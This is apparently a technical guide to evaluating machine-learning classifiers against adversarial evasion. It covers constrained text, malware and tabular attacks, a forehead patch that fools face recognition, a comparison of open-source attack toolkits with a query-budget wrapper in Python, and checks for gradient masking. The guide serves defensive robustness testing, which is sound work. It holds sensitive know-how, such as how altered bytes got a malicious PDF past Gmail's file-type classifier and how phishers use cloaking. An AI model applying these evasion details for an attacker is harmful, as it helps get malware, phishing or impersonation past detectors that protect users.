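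Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human judges. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that replacing an adjective with its opposite could deceive BERTScore, a common similarity score. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether examples from two word-swapping attacks kept their meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the proposed minimum of 4. When the researchers raised one attack's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20. Most of the attack's apparent success had come from invalid examples. The stricter thresholds must also reject some valid examples, so an attacker could succeed more often than the lower figure suggests.

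Query limits matter for text as much as for images. BeamAttack averaged 499 queries per example in the fact-checking test but 15,458 for rumours on social media. Sending 15,458 queries would take over four hours at one per second and more than four years at ten a day. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) allowed only 50 queries. BeamAttack and an older word-swapping attack, BERT-ATTACK, used all or nearly all of the 50. Having a language model rephrase passages worked better than BERT-ATTACK on longer texts.

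Testing only weak changes can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), mild word swaps, extra spaces and a short harmless phrase mostly failed to get spam past a classifier, but the paper rightly does not conclude that the classifier is robust. For classifiers that screen prompts to language models, an altered prompt is likewise a valid test case only if it still makes the same request.

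### Software files that still run

*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes altered malicious programs that only follow the file format, those that also run, and those that still do their original harm. Only the last kind is useful to an attacker, so *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) limits its attacks to changes that preserve the program's function and cause no error when Windows loads it.

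A detector's features may include the system functions that a program calls. An attacker can add or remove any of them in the feature space. Adding an unused function to the real file is usually harmless, but removing one that the program needs will break the program. Testers who ignore this will count broken programs as successful attacks.

The surest way to check that an altered program still works is to run it and the original on isolated machines and compare what they do. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of detectors that watch a program's behaviour, did this with virtual machines. It notes that some differences between runs may be due to chance, so a tester should run each version several times before deciding that a change broke the program.

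In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, the classifier Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type and choose a suitable malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, it may never reach the PDF scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file.

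The attack uses gradients to find the byte positions that matter most, tries new values there, and keeps the change that most increases the error. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90 percent of the time, but this test did not require the files to still work. The researchers then restricted the attack to "blind spots", bytes such as comments that can change without affecting what the file does. On seven common formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90 percent of the time. Requiring valid inputs removed most of the success of the word-swapping attacks. Although the two sets of files differ, the same requirement seems to have forced the attacker to change only a few more bytes here, because file formats contain a lot of unused space.

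The number of changed bytes measures how hard the attack is, not whether anyone would notice it. As Nasr and colleagues say, a program with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it does harm.

With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent one altered malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, and they had to remove its file extension and evade other file-type checks. The test shows that the whole chain of checks can fail, but not how often.

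Limiting queries would not have prevented this attack, because Google had published the same model that Gmail used. Retraining the model from a different random start and keeping the new parameters private would have helped somewhat. With ten bytes changed, examples built on one substitute model then succeeded 35 percent of the time instead of 90, though attackers who trained several substitutes recovered much of the difference. Google has since deployed a stronger defence, and a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20 percent of the time.

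### Records that could exist

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on classifiers of records, sorts the constraints into three kinds: some fields can't change, each field has a permitted type and range, and some fields depend on others. Researchers enforced dependencies between fields least often, in only 28 of the studies reviewed, and enforced all three kinds in only 13.

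A small loan classifier shows why this matters. It uses three fields, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- **Past defaults (d)**, out of a maximum of four. The lender gets this from a credit agency, so the applicant can't change it.
- **Loan amount (a)**, out of a maximum of $20,000. The applicant chooses it.
- **Monthly payment (p)**, out of a maximum of $400. The lender computes it as one fiftieth of the loan, so after rescaling p always equals a.

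The classifier refuses a loan if the score s = d − 2a + 3p − 0.8 is above zero, where d, a and p are the applicant's past defaults, the loan amount and the monthly payment, each scaled. The loan amount might have a negative weight because the lender's larger loans went to safer customers. An applicant with two past defaults asks for $10,000, with a payment of $200 a month. All three scaled values are 0.5, so the score is 0.2 and the classifier refuses the loan.

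With a budget of ε = 0.1 per field, an unconstrained gradient attack lowers d, raises a and lowers p:

| Version | Defaults | Loan | Payment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | $10,000 | $200 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Unconstrained attack | 1.6 | $12,000 | $160 | −0.4 | Approve |
| Defaults held fixed | 2 | $12,000 | $160 | −0.3 | Approve |
| All constraints enforced | 2 | $8,000 | $160 | 0.1 | Refuse |

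The unconstrained attack produces a failure that no real applicant could cause, since nobody has 1.6 defaults and the monthly payment on a $12,000 loan here is $240. Holding the defaults fixed still leaves an impossible payment. With all the constraints in force, the score is a − 0.3, so the applicant would have to ask for less than $6,000. That change exceeds the attack's budget, and the applicant would give up over $4,000 of the loan they wanted. The lender may also be right to approve the smaller loan.

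This conclusion assumes that the lender computes the payment itself. If the endpoint accepts all three fields from the caller without checking them, someone with access could submit the impossible record, and the unconstrained result would reflect a real weakness.

Attacks enforce such rules in different ways. CAPGD, one of the attacks used in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), adapts PGD to records and turns each rule into a penalty that it can reduce using gradients. Because a penalty discourages violations without preventing them all, *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports the size of the remaining violations alongside robust accuracy, using credit-scoring data with six relations between fields.

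*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical constraints. The attack first learns rules from ordinary records. It then alters a record with gradient steps scaled to each field's range and designed to change few fields, rounding whole-number fields and switching each categorical value as a whole. Finally, the solver adjusts some of the fields until the record obeys every learned rule.

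The researchers compared attacks on a phishing detector that uses ten features of a web page. Only 3.3 percent of the examples from ordinary PGD obeyed the learned rules. With CaFA, 77.7 percent both obeyed the rules and fooled the detector before the final repair, and 87.6 percent did so afterwards. But in a separate test on bank records, rules of the same type caught only 7.9 percent of records that the researchers had deliberately made impossible. A second type caught 75.1 percent, but more than a tenth of genuine records also broke those rules.

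Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to rebuild 11 real phishing sites to match the attack's output. Up to six of them (about 55 percent) evaded the detector, and the pages looked the same as before. With so few sites, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 23 to 83 percent. Adding the learned rules gave no improvement over keeping the number of changed fields small, because the rules missed subtle relations between different kinds of links. For a lender's own classifier, having someone who knows the data write down the main rules is probably better than relying on learned rules alone.

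### Patches that survive the camera

In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object and a camera produces the input. The attacker can't set exact pixel values, since distance, angle, light and the printer all alter them. The allowed change is usually a patch with any pattern but a limited size and position, so the standard ε limit on pixel changes doesn't apply.

The standard search, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern δ with the highest average loss over many simulated views:

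max over δ of the average over t of L(t(x, δ), y)

Here t places the patch in the scene x and then applies a random turn, blur or change of brightness. Suppose one patch raises the loss by 9 from straight ahead but has no effect from three other angles, for an average of 2.25. Another raises it by 4 from all four angles. The search selects the second, even though the first raises the loss more in a single photo taken from straight ahead. Averaging also requires more computation. With 30 views per step, 100 steps take 3,000 gradient computations, and a black-box attacker would need thousands of queries.

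Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (September 2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used a simpler search to design a grey, symmetrical patch for the forehead. They started with a blank patch and repeatedly tried 32 random blobs, keeping whichever most reduced the similarity score between photos of the same person. The search averaged over pairs of photos rather than over simulated angles and lighting. It used scores from one face-recognition model, ArcFace, and the researchers then tried the patch on another, FaceNet, which they had not used in the design.

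Ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, once indoors and once in daylight, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The models compared each video frame with a public collection of faces and ten photos of each participant. The table shows the share of frames in which each model picked the wrong person.

| Collection and lighting | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
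| LFW, indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| LFW, outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA, indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA, outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

Surprisingly, the patch worked better on FaceNet, the model it wasn't designed for. FaceNet seems easily fooled by anything on the forehead. In a digital test on LFW, pasting on another person's forehead fooled FaceNet 68.2 percent of the time and ArcFace 5.7 percent, while the designed patch fooled them 86.4 and 80.7 percent of the time. The filmed test had no plain patch for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the forehead.

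ArcFace still identified the wearer correctly in 28 to 37 percent of frames, so a system that acts on any good match during a minute of video might well recognise them. Although the test used thousands of frames, its sample was only ten people. The patch is also conspicuous, which would matter at a staffed border gate but less for an unattended camera.

The paper gives the number of queries needed for the search as about 10,000 in one place and 20,000 in another, or roughly three to six hours at one query per second. None of these queries went to FaceNet. Since the same patch is meant to work for anyone, an attacker would need to run the search only once.

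### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), presents three case studies. One of them is the source of the 100 phishing pages mentioned earlier, which relied on tricks such as cropping. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify a single attacker who computed gradients. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, a summary of a 2023 talk by two of the same researchers, lists 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

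Some real tactics keep the classifier from seeing the harmful content. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that staff at five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed the companies' email defences. The researchers had to build a crawler to get past cloaking, in which a site shows security scanners a harmless page and shows the phishing page only to likely victims. Robust accuracy can't measure this kind of evasion, because the classifier may correctly classify the harmless page it receives. The study's sample leaves out any phishing email that fooled its recipient.

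Nasr and colleagues note that malware authors likewise use older methods, producing endless variants of a file through encryption and equivalent code. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that blind changes, made without querying the model or knowing anything about it, are the most practical attack, because outsiders lack the gradients and cannot query the system.

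Miao et al. (2023) tested the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which was issuing over 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. An attack technique published against an older version still fooled one of the two classifiers that a phishing page has to get past.

The lack of known gradient attacks is reasonable evidence that they are rare, but some may have gone unnoticed, because an altered file doesn't reveal how its bytes were chosen. Attackers also have little reason to compute gradients while simple changes, such as cropping a screenshot, work. They could have more reason where simple changes fail and the model is public. Nasr and colleagues present Magika as such a case, since changing a few bytes was easier than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner. A company that publishes its model should therefore treat white-box attacks as a realistic threat, while one that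 keeps its model private should start by testing simple changes.

None of these studies covers evasion of deployed fraud or credit classifiers, and banks have little reason to publish their failures. A lender can look for evasion by searching its own logs for refused applicants who soon reapply with slightly different figures, though many of them will have decided to borrow less.

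## Choosing and running an open-source toolkit

Researchers have released free software for most of the attacks described so far, so a tester rarely has to write one from scratch. The choice of toolkit still affects the result. Two toolkits can offer attacks with the same name but different code and default settings, and the weaker version makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

### What the toolkits cover

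The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library, is the broadest collection. IBM started it and, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The table compares ART with nine alternatives. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are libraries for building neural networks, and AdvLib is short for Adversarial Library.

| Toolkit | Inputs | Works with | Gradient-based attacks | Attacks that need only scores or labels |
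|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, Carlini and Wagner, patches | Square Attack, HopSkipJump, boundary attack |
| Foolbox | Mainly images | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | PGD, DDN and others | Several label-only attacks |
| CleverHans | Mainly images | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner | HopSkipJump |
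| Torchattacks | Images | PyTorch | FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and others | Square Attack |
| AdvLib | Mainly images | PyTorch | Auto-PGD, DDN and other minimum-change attacks | None |
| SecML-Torch | Mainly images | PyTorch | Its own PGD and DDN, more through Foolbox and AdvLib | None of its own |
| AutoAttack with RobustBench | Images | Mainly PyTorch | Auto-PGD, FAB | Square Attack |
| BlackboxBench | Images | PyTorch | On substitute models only | 59 black-box attacks, 30 of them transfer attacks |
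| TextAttack | Text | Any function from text to scores | A few | Word and character swaps |
| Counterfit | Images, tables, text | Any function that returns predictions | None of its own | Attacks borrowed from ART and TextAttack |

Some toolkits are maintained more actively than others. ART's latest release, 1.20.1, dates from 7 July 2025 and has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on the download tracker pepy.tech. As of June 2026, OpenTrain, a directory of research code, listed the last change to ART's code as 12 December 2025. Foolbox also has an MIT licence, but its latest release, 3.3.4, dates from March 2024, according to PyUp. Its developers test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021, and expect newer versions to work. SecML-Torch, now at version 1.4, looks more active, with a public roadmap and more attacks under development.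 Part of the online documentation for CleverHans still describes the "session" interface of TensorFlow 1, which TensorFlow 2 replaced. For the remaining toolkits, a company should check the project's own page for the date of the last change and for the licence, since some research code forbids commercial use.

Slow upkeep can also make the testing machine a security risk. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists two flaws in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs in sequence. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, the component loads model files in a way that lets a malicious file run code on the machine. *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* describes a similar risk from text that a user enters as the name of a loss function. Both flaws affect every version up to 1.20.1, and Red Hat's record of the first flaw (2026) lists no fixed version. A tester who uses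 ART without that component avoids both, but it still makes sense to run tests on an isolated machine that holds no production passwords.

### Wrapping a model whose gradients are available

The tester first puts the model in a wrapper, code that gives every attack the same way to send inputs and read results. A white-box attack needs the network, a loss and the range of valid input values. In Foolbox, the tester wraps the model with one line, `fb.PyTorchModel(model, bounds=(0, 1))`, and the attack supplies the loss. In ART, the tester usually passes the loss to the wrapper.

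A mistake in the wrapper can change the result more than the choice of attack. Many image classifiers first subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, often about 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tester applies a budget of ε = 8/255 after that step, the real budget is 8 × 0.225, or 1.8 grey levels, and the classifier looks far more robust than it is. ART's wrappers have a `preprocessing` setting for the mean and standard deviation, so that the budget applies to the original pixels.

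The wrapper should also return logits rather than probabilities where it can, because rounding can turn the gradients of very confident probabilities into zeros. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation recommends this for Keras models.

Most toolkits assume that the category with the highest score becomes the label, but the forum hides a photo if any banned category reaches its threshold. The tester can handle this by adding a final layer with two outputs, "hide" and "show". The "hide" output is the largest value of score minus threshold among the banned categories, and the "show" output is always zero. With thresholds of 0.50, a weapon score of 0.62 and a nudity score of 0.10 give outputs of 0.12 and 0, so "hide" wins. If an attack lowers the weapon score to 0.45, the outputs become −0.05 and 0, and "show" wins. Most standard attacks will then optimize for the member's actual goal.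 Attacks that use the DLR loss won't work because it requires at least three categories, so the standard AutoAttack can't run on this two-output model unchanged.

The tester should also supply the true labels. Without them, ART's attacks use the model's own predictions instead. If the model already mistakes a gun for a hairdryer, the attack alters the photo to change the prediction from "hairdryer", and the new prediction may be "gun", which is correct.

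### Wrapping an endpoint

When the tester has access only to an endpoint, the toolkit needs a function that sends an input and returns scores or a label. ART's wrapper, `BlackBoxClassifier`, takes that function, the dimensions of the input and the number of categories. The tester has to add the query limit, because the default settings can allow far too many queries for a real endpoint. ART's version of the boundary attack, the label-only method from 2017, defaults to up to 5,000 rounds, with up to 25 trials per round and 20 samples per trial. That allows 2.5 million queries for one photo, which would take 29 days at one request per second. One full round uses 500 queries, more than a forum member can send in a month.

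The outline below enforces the limit for one photo. The tester supplies `send`, which uploads the image, writes the log entry and reports whether the request worked and whether the photo appeared.

```python
import time
import numpy as np

class BudgetSpent(Exception):
    pass

class PhotoTest:
    def __init__(self, original, send, budget):
        self.original, self.send, self.budget = original, send, budget
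        self.used, self.cache = 0, {}
        self.best, self.best_size = None, float("inf")

    def ask(self, image):
        levels = np.round(image * 255).astype(np.uint8)  # as in a file
        key = levels.tobytes()
        if key in self.cache:
            return self.cache[key]
        for attempt in range(4):
            if self.used >= self.budget:
                raise BudgetSpent
            self.used += 1                     # refusals count too
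            ok, shown = self.send(levels)
            if ok:
                break
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)           # 1, 2, 4, then 8 seconds
        else:
            raise ConnectionError("four failures in a row")
        size = np.abs(levels / 255 - self.original).max()
        if shown and size < self.best_size:
            self.best, self.best_size = levels, size
        self.cache[key] = [0, 1] if shown else [1, 0]
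        return self.cache[key]

    def predict(self, batch):
        return np.array([self.ask(image) for image in batch])
```

A label-only attack from ART can then use it like this:

```python
test = PhotoTest(photo, send, budget=300)
target = BlackBoxClassifier(test.predict, input_shape=photo.shape,
                            nb_classes=2, clip_values=(0, 1))
try:
    HopSkipJump(target, norm=np.inf).generate(photo[None])
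except BudgetSpent:
    pass
passed_within_budget = test.best_size <= 12 / 255
```

The cache saves queries when an attack sends the same image twice. Real attackers can also cache answers, so a cached answer doesn't count towards the query budget. The tester should turn the cache off if the service gives varying answers to the same image, since the attack would otherwise see only the first one.

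Rounding to whole grey levels before the lookup matters because it makes the test respond to tiny changes as the real service would. When an attack estimates gradients from changes of a tenth of a grey level, rounding will often produce the same file again. The cache then returns the old answer, and the attack makes no progress.

When the budget runs out, the exception stops the attack before the toolkit can return an image, so the wrapper keeps the successful image with the smallest change. The wrapper in *AttackBench*, the comparison of attack implementations mentioned earlier, instead returns the correct label and a gradient of zero after the last permitted pass, so the attack runs to its normal end but gets no new information. That method suits code that can't handle an exception, but it wastes some computing time.

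Each photo needs its own `PhotoTest`, because photos in a batch would share the same 300 queries. A photo whose test ends in a connection error has no result and shouldn't count as correctly classified. For a score-based attack, `send` would return the scores, and `ask` would pass them on instead of the zeros and ones.

### One attack, several implementations

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations from six toolkits (ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, AdvLib and DeepRobust) and from code that the attacks' inventors had published. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models. To save computing time, they ran only 35 on four ImageNet models, leaving out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, and allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

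The optimality score compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε with the curve from the best result that any implementation found for each image:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best combined result leaves no image correctly classified, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best combined curve. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so the full rectangle has an area of 9. If A* is 3 and A is 4.5, the attack scores (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75 percent. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The published scores average this figure over the models for each dataset.

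Auto-PGD shows how far apart versions of one attack can be:

| Dataset and distance | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, l2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, l∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low l1 score to random restarts. Auto-PGD needs a fixed ε, so the benchmark searched for the smallest one that worked, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until it could narrow the range by binary search. The benchmark split 2,000 passes across ten values of ε, so each gets about 200 passes, or 100 steps. The original code and AdvLib start the attack once per value, but ART starts it five times. ART can therefore use up to 1,000 passes on a single ε at which the attack keeps failing, and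 the search may stop before it reaches smaller values.

This penalty depends on the benchmark's limit. If a tester fixes ε at 8/255 and lets all five restarts finish, the attack takes longer but is no weaker, since extra restarts can only find more errors. The 26 percent therefore doesn't mean that ART misses three quarters of the adversarial examples. Restarts may not explain the whole l1 gap, because the strong version is a variant of Auto-PGD that Croce and Hein designed for l1 in 2021, while ART's documentation cites only their 2020 paper for all three distances.

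The ImageNet gaps are also likely due to different losses, since the original code used cross-entropy there and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default. Unless told otherwise, ART uses whatever loss the tester gave the wrapper, so a tester who accepts the defaults could run into both problems. Better losses may still appear. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) report that starting with cross-entropy and changing the loss during the run makes the untargeted attack almost as effective as the targeted one, which takes more compute.

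Later versions of ART don't seem to have changed this. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation page *art.attacks.evasion* still gives five restarts and no fixed loss as the defaults for Auto-PGD, and the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* list no change to the attack. The documentation can lag behind the code, though. Its overview still lists MXNet, which version 1.20.0 dropped. It is safest to set `nb_random_init` and `loss_type` explicitly and record both in the test report.

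Default settings differ just as much between ART and Torchattacks:

| Auto-PGD default | ART | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change (ε) | 0.3 | 8/255, or about 0.031 |
| Steps per start | 100 | 10 |
| Random starts | 5 | 1 |
| Loss | The wrapper's own | Cross-entropy |

ART's default budget of 0.3 lets an attack change every pixel value by up to 76 grey levels when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, which anyone would notice. If the tester forgets to rescale pixels from 0–255, 0.3 is less than one grey level and the attack has almost no effect. Torchattacks has a sensible default budget but takes only 10 steps, compared with up to 500 in ART. A tester should raise the number of steps, since Huang and colleagues found that results after 10 steps can greatly overstate robustness.

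Even AutoAttack differs between toolkits. ART's AutoAttack class runs ordinary PGD, Auto-PGD with two losses, DeepFool (an older minimum-change attack) and Square Attack. It leaves out FAB and, in its usual untargeted mode, the targeted DLR attack that exposed several weak defences in Croce and Hein's tests. A figure from ART's version is therefore not comparable with one from RobustBench.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. Torchattacks' DeepFool and one of Foolbox's l0 attacks could crash while processing a batch. Foolbox's version of another attack, by Brendel, Bethge and colleagues, fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38 to 43 percent of images, even with no limit on how much it could change them. A crash is obvious, but a tester could easily mistake this low success rate for robustness. Most of the top scores came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original code. One precaution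 is to run each toolkit on a RobustBench model first and compare the result with the published figure.

### Running the test after every change

A company that retrains its classifier every month may want the test to run automatically, like its other software checks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source framework for this, with more than 50 attacks. Before running the slow attacks, the framework estimates robustness from how well the model's internal features separate the categories, which takes about a thirtieth as long. It also looks for signs of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make attacks fail even though the model is still vulnerable. It reports results in SARIF, a standard output format for code-checking tools, so developers can see them next to their other warnings.

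Talluri reports that the quick estimate ranked models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.81 means the two methods disagree on the order of roughly one pair of models in ten. That is good enough for deciding which model to test first, but not for approving one. The gradient-masking check was right in 92 percent of the cases it flagged, but this figure does not show how many cases it missed. Talluri notes that the research behind the quick estimate covered only convolutional networks, so it may not work for vision transformers. A single independent researcher built the framework, and a company should try it on models with known results before letting it block a release.

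Sampling error also affects any automatic check. With 200 photos and a robust accuracy near 85 percent, the margin is about five percentage points, so a fixed pass mark would sometimes reject a model that was no worse than the last. Comparing the two versions on the same photos can detect smaller changes. Suppose that, after retraining, the attack succeeds on 12 photos where it used to fail and fails on 3 where it used to succeed. Robust accuracy has dropped by 4.5 points, which is within the margin. But if the two versions were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5 percent of the time, so the drop is worth investigating.

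### Three common cases

For an in-house image model that has at least four categories and picks the one with the highest score, the original AutoAttack code is the best start, because its results are comparable with RobustBench. The image-screening service uses thresholds instead, so SecML-Torch suits it better. The tester can swap in a custom loss, run attacks from AdvLib and Foolbox through the same interface, and keep the worst result for each photo. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd* makes restarts and loss explicit settings, so they are easy to record. ART is worth adding for patches and for its composite attack, which combines rotation with changes of hue, brightness and contrast. It is also the natural choice for tabular models built with scikit-learn or XGBoost.

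For a hosted endpoint, ART with the wrapper above is the quickest way to begin, and Square Attack is a reasonable choice if the endpoint returns scores. ART's attacks for endpoints that return only labels are rather old. They include HopSkipJump and the boundary attack but not RayS, ADBA or DPAttack, which all fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 more often within 100 queries in the tests by Liu and colleagues. A company that tried only HopSkipJump could wrongly conclude that its upload limit protects the forum. The tester should therefore run at least one newer attack from its inventors' code, through the same `predict` function so that the same counter applies. BlackboxBench can supply the transfer attacks. Counterfit adds a command line but mostly runs attacks from ART and TextAttack, so there is little reason to start with it.

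TextAttack is the obvious choice for a text classifier, because ART lists no evasion attacks for written text. Its wrapper needs only a function that takes a list of texts and returns scores, so it works for a local model or an endpoint. TextAttack also has its own cache and query budget. Each attack has four parts that the tester can change separately: the goal, the permitted changes, the constraints on the result and the search method. The constraints need the most care, because loose ones accounted for most of the apparent success of a word-swapping attack that Morris and colleagues examined. The tester should include look-alike characters as well as word swaps, and have people read a sample of the successful texts before reporting a success rate.

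## Checking that a failed attack means a robust classifier

When an attack fails on 85 percent of the banned photos, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be faulty, and the reported robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Published research has often mistaken a faulty attack for a robust classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one year of a leading conference and found that seven relied on attackers being unable to use the gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within each defence's stated limits on attackers.

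### How a test reports robustness that isn't there

When an attack fails against a classifier that isn't robust, the most common cause is gradient masking, or misleading gradients. An ordinary preprocessing step can produce it. Suppose the service rounds each input value to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the toy model with the weights (2, −1, 0.5). Small changes to (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), such as raising the first value to 0.301, then don't change the score, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero for all three values. PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester records a correct classification. Yet the earlier adversarial example, (0.1, 0.4, 0.0), passes through the rounding unchanged and still scores −0.2.

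Athalye and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real preprocessing step g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it treats g as if it did nothing:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = g(x)

For the toy model, this gives the weights again, and the attack succeeds. The approximation works because g(x) is close to x. If g changes its input too much for this, the tester can replace g with a smooth approximation, again only on the backward pass. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations.

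Random preprocessing, such as shifting each photo by a random amount, changes the gradient from one run to the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many runs and which attackers also use for printed patches. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 1, and the gradients from single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. One run then gives the right sign only 54 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for an average of 100 runs and 98 percent for an average of 400.

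In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the original tests of several defences on 100 images each and then repaired the attacks.

| Defence | Fault in the original test | Robust accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes the logits very large | Gradients too small for the computer to represent | 95% | 1% |
| JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the scores | Attack built on a model without them | 74% | 1% |
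| Random shifts and rotations | No averaging over the randomness | 32% | 0% |
| Several networks voting together | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| An extra "reject" category for suspicious images | Attack stopped too early or got stuck in that category | 75% | 3% |

They also found a fault in the attack code. At the time, the versions of PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last image of a run even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In one test, this hid adversarial examples for 23 percent of the images. The `PhotoTest` wrapper in the previous section avoids the problem by keeping the best image.

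JPEG compression matters for the image-screening service because the forum may recompress uploads. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on a model that answers questions about images. JPEG compression cut the attack success rate from 93.3 to 21.6 percent, but optimising the attack through the compression raised it to 53.3 percent. Compression did protect the model, but much less than the first result suggested.

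The compression setting also affects the measured accuracy. In their own tests, Lin and colleagues used strong compression (JPEG quality 20) against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95, and the model kept 70.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 58.5 percent when they added an attack prepared for qualities of 10 to 95. A tester should therefore find out which setting the forum uses and prepare the attack for it.

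### The checks, in order

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a long checklist for finding such faults, and Pintor and colleagues suggest an order for some of the checks. For the screening service, a sensible sequence is:

1. **Compare the copy with the served system.** The tester sends the same unaltered photos and some successful adversarial examples to both. If an image fools the copy but not the service, the attack has probably left out a step such as recompression. The tester should add that step to the attack before drawing any conclusion about robustness.
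2. **Inspect the gradient on about ten photos.** A gradient of exactly zero, or an error, means that the attack has nothing to follow. Using logits instead of probabilities may fix it, and otherwise the tester needs BPDA.
3. **Fix the randomness.** With one random choice held constant, the attack should become much more successful. If it doesn't, the randomness is not what stopped it, and the attack probably has another fault. The tester then restores the randomness and averages over more runs until robust accuracy stops falling.
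4. **Remove the limit on ε.** Success should reach 100 percent. At an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attack can turn any photo into plain grey, and no classifier can tell which grey picture used to show a gun. A lower success rate means that the search is getting stuck. Success should also never fall as ε grows.
5. **Double the number of steps.** Robust accuracy should barely change. Suya and colleagues saw one transfer attack go from under 20 percent success to nearly 80 percent when they let it run long enough. PGD should also do better than FGSM, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.
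6. **Run black-box attacks on the same photos.** The white-box attack should succeed on almost every photo on which Square Attack, a label-only attack or random noise succeeds. If it fails on many of them, the gradients are probably masked or the attack is badly tuned. The comparison has to be photo by photo, because similar averages can hide different failures.
7. **Transfer images from a similar model.** The best substitute is often the same classifier without its defence. If images built on it do better than a direct attack, the defence is interfering with the direct attack's gradients.

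In a sound evaluation, white-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks and found that even the most advanced had little success against simple adversarially trained models. If a black-box attack easily beats a supposedly robust classifier, that is therefore a reason to distrust the white-box result.

A failed check shows that the attack could be improved, but not how far robust accuracy would fall under a better one. When Pintor and colleagues removed the limit on ε for six published robust models, the attacks still failed on at least two of ten images for every model. Two of those models remain on RobustBench with the robust accuracies measured with AutoAttack, 59.53 and 41.44 percent. Perhaps nobody has found the better attack, or the attacks get stuck only when ε is far larger than the test allows.

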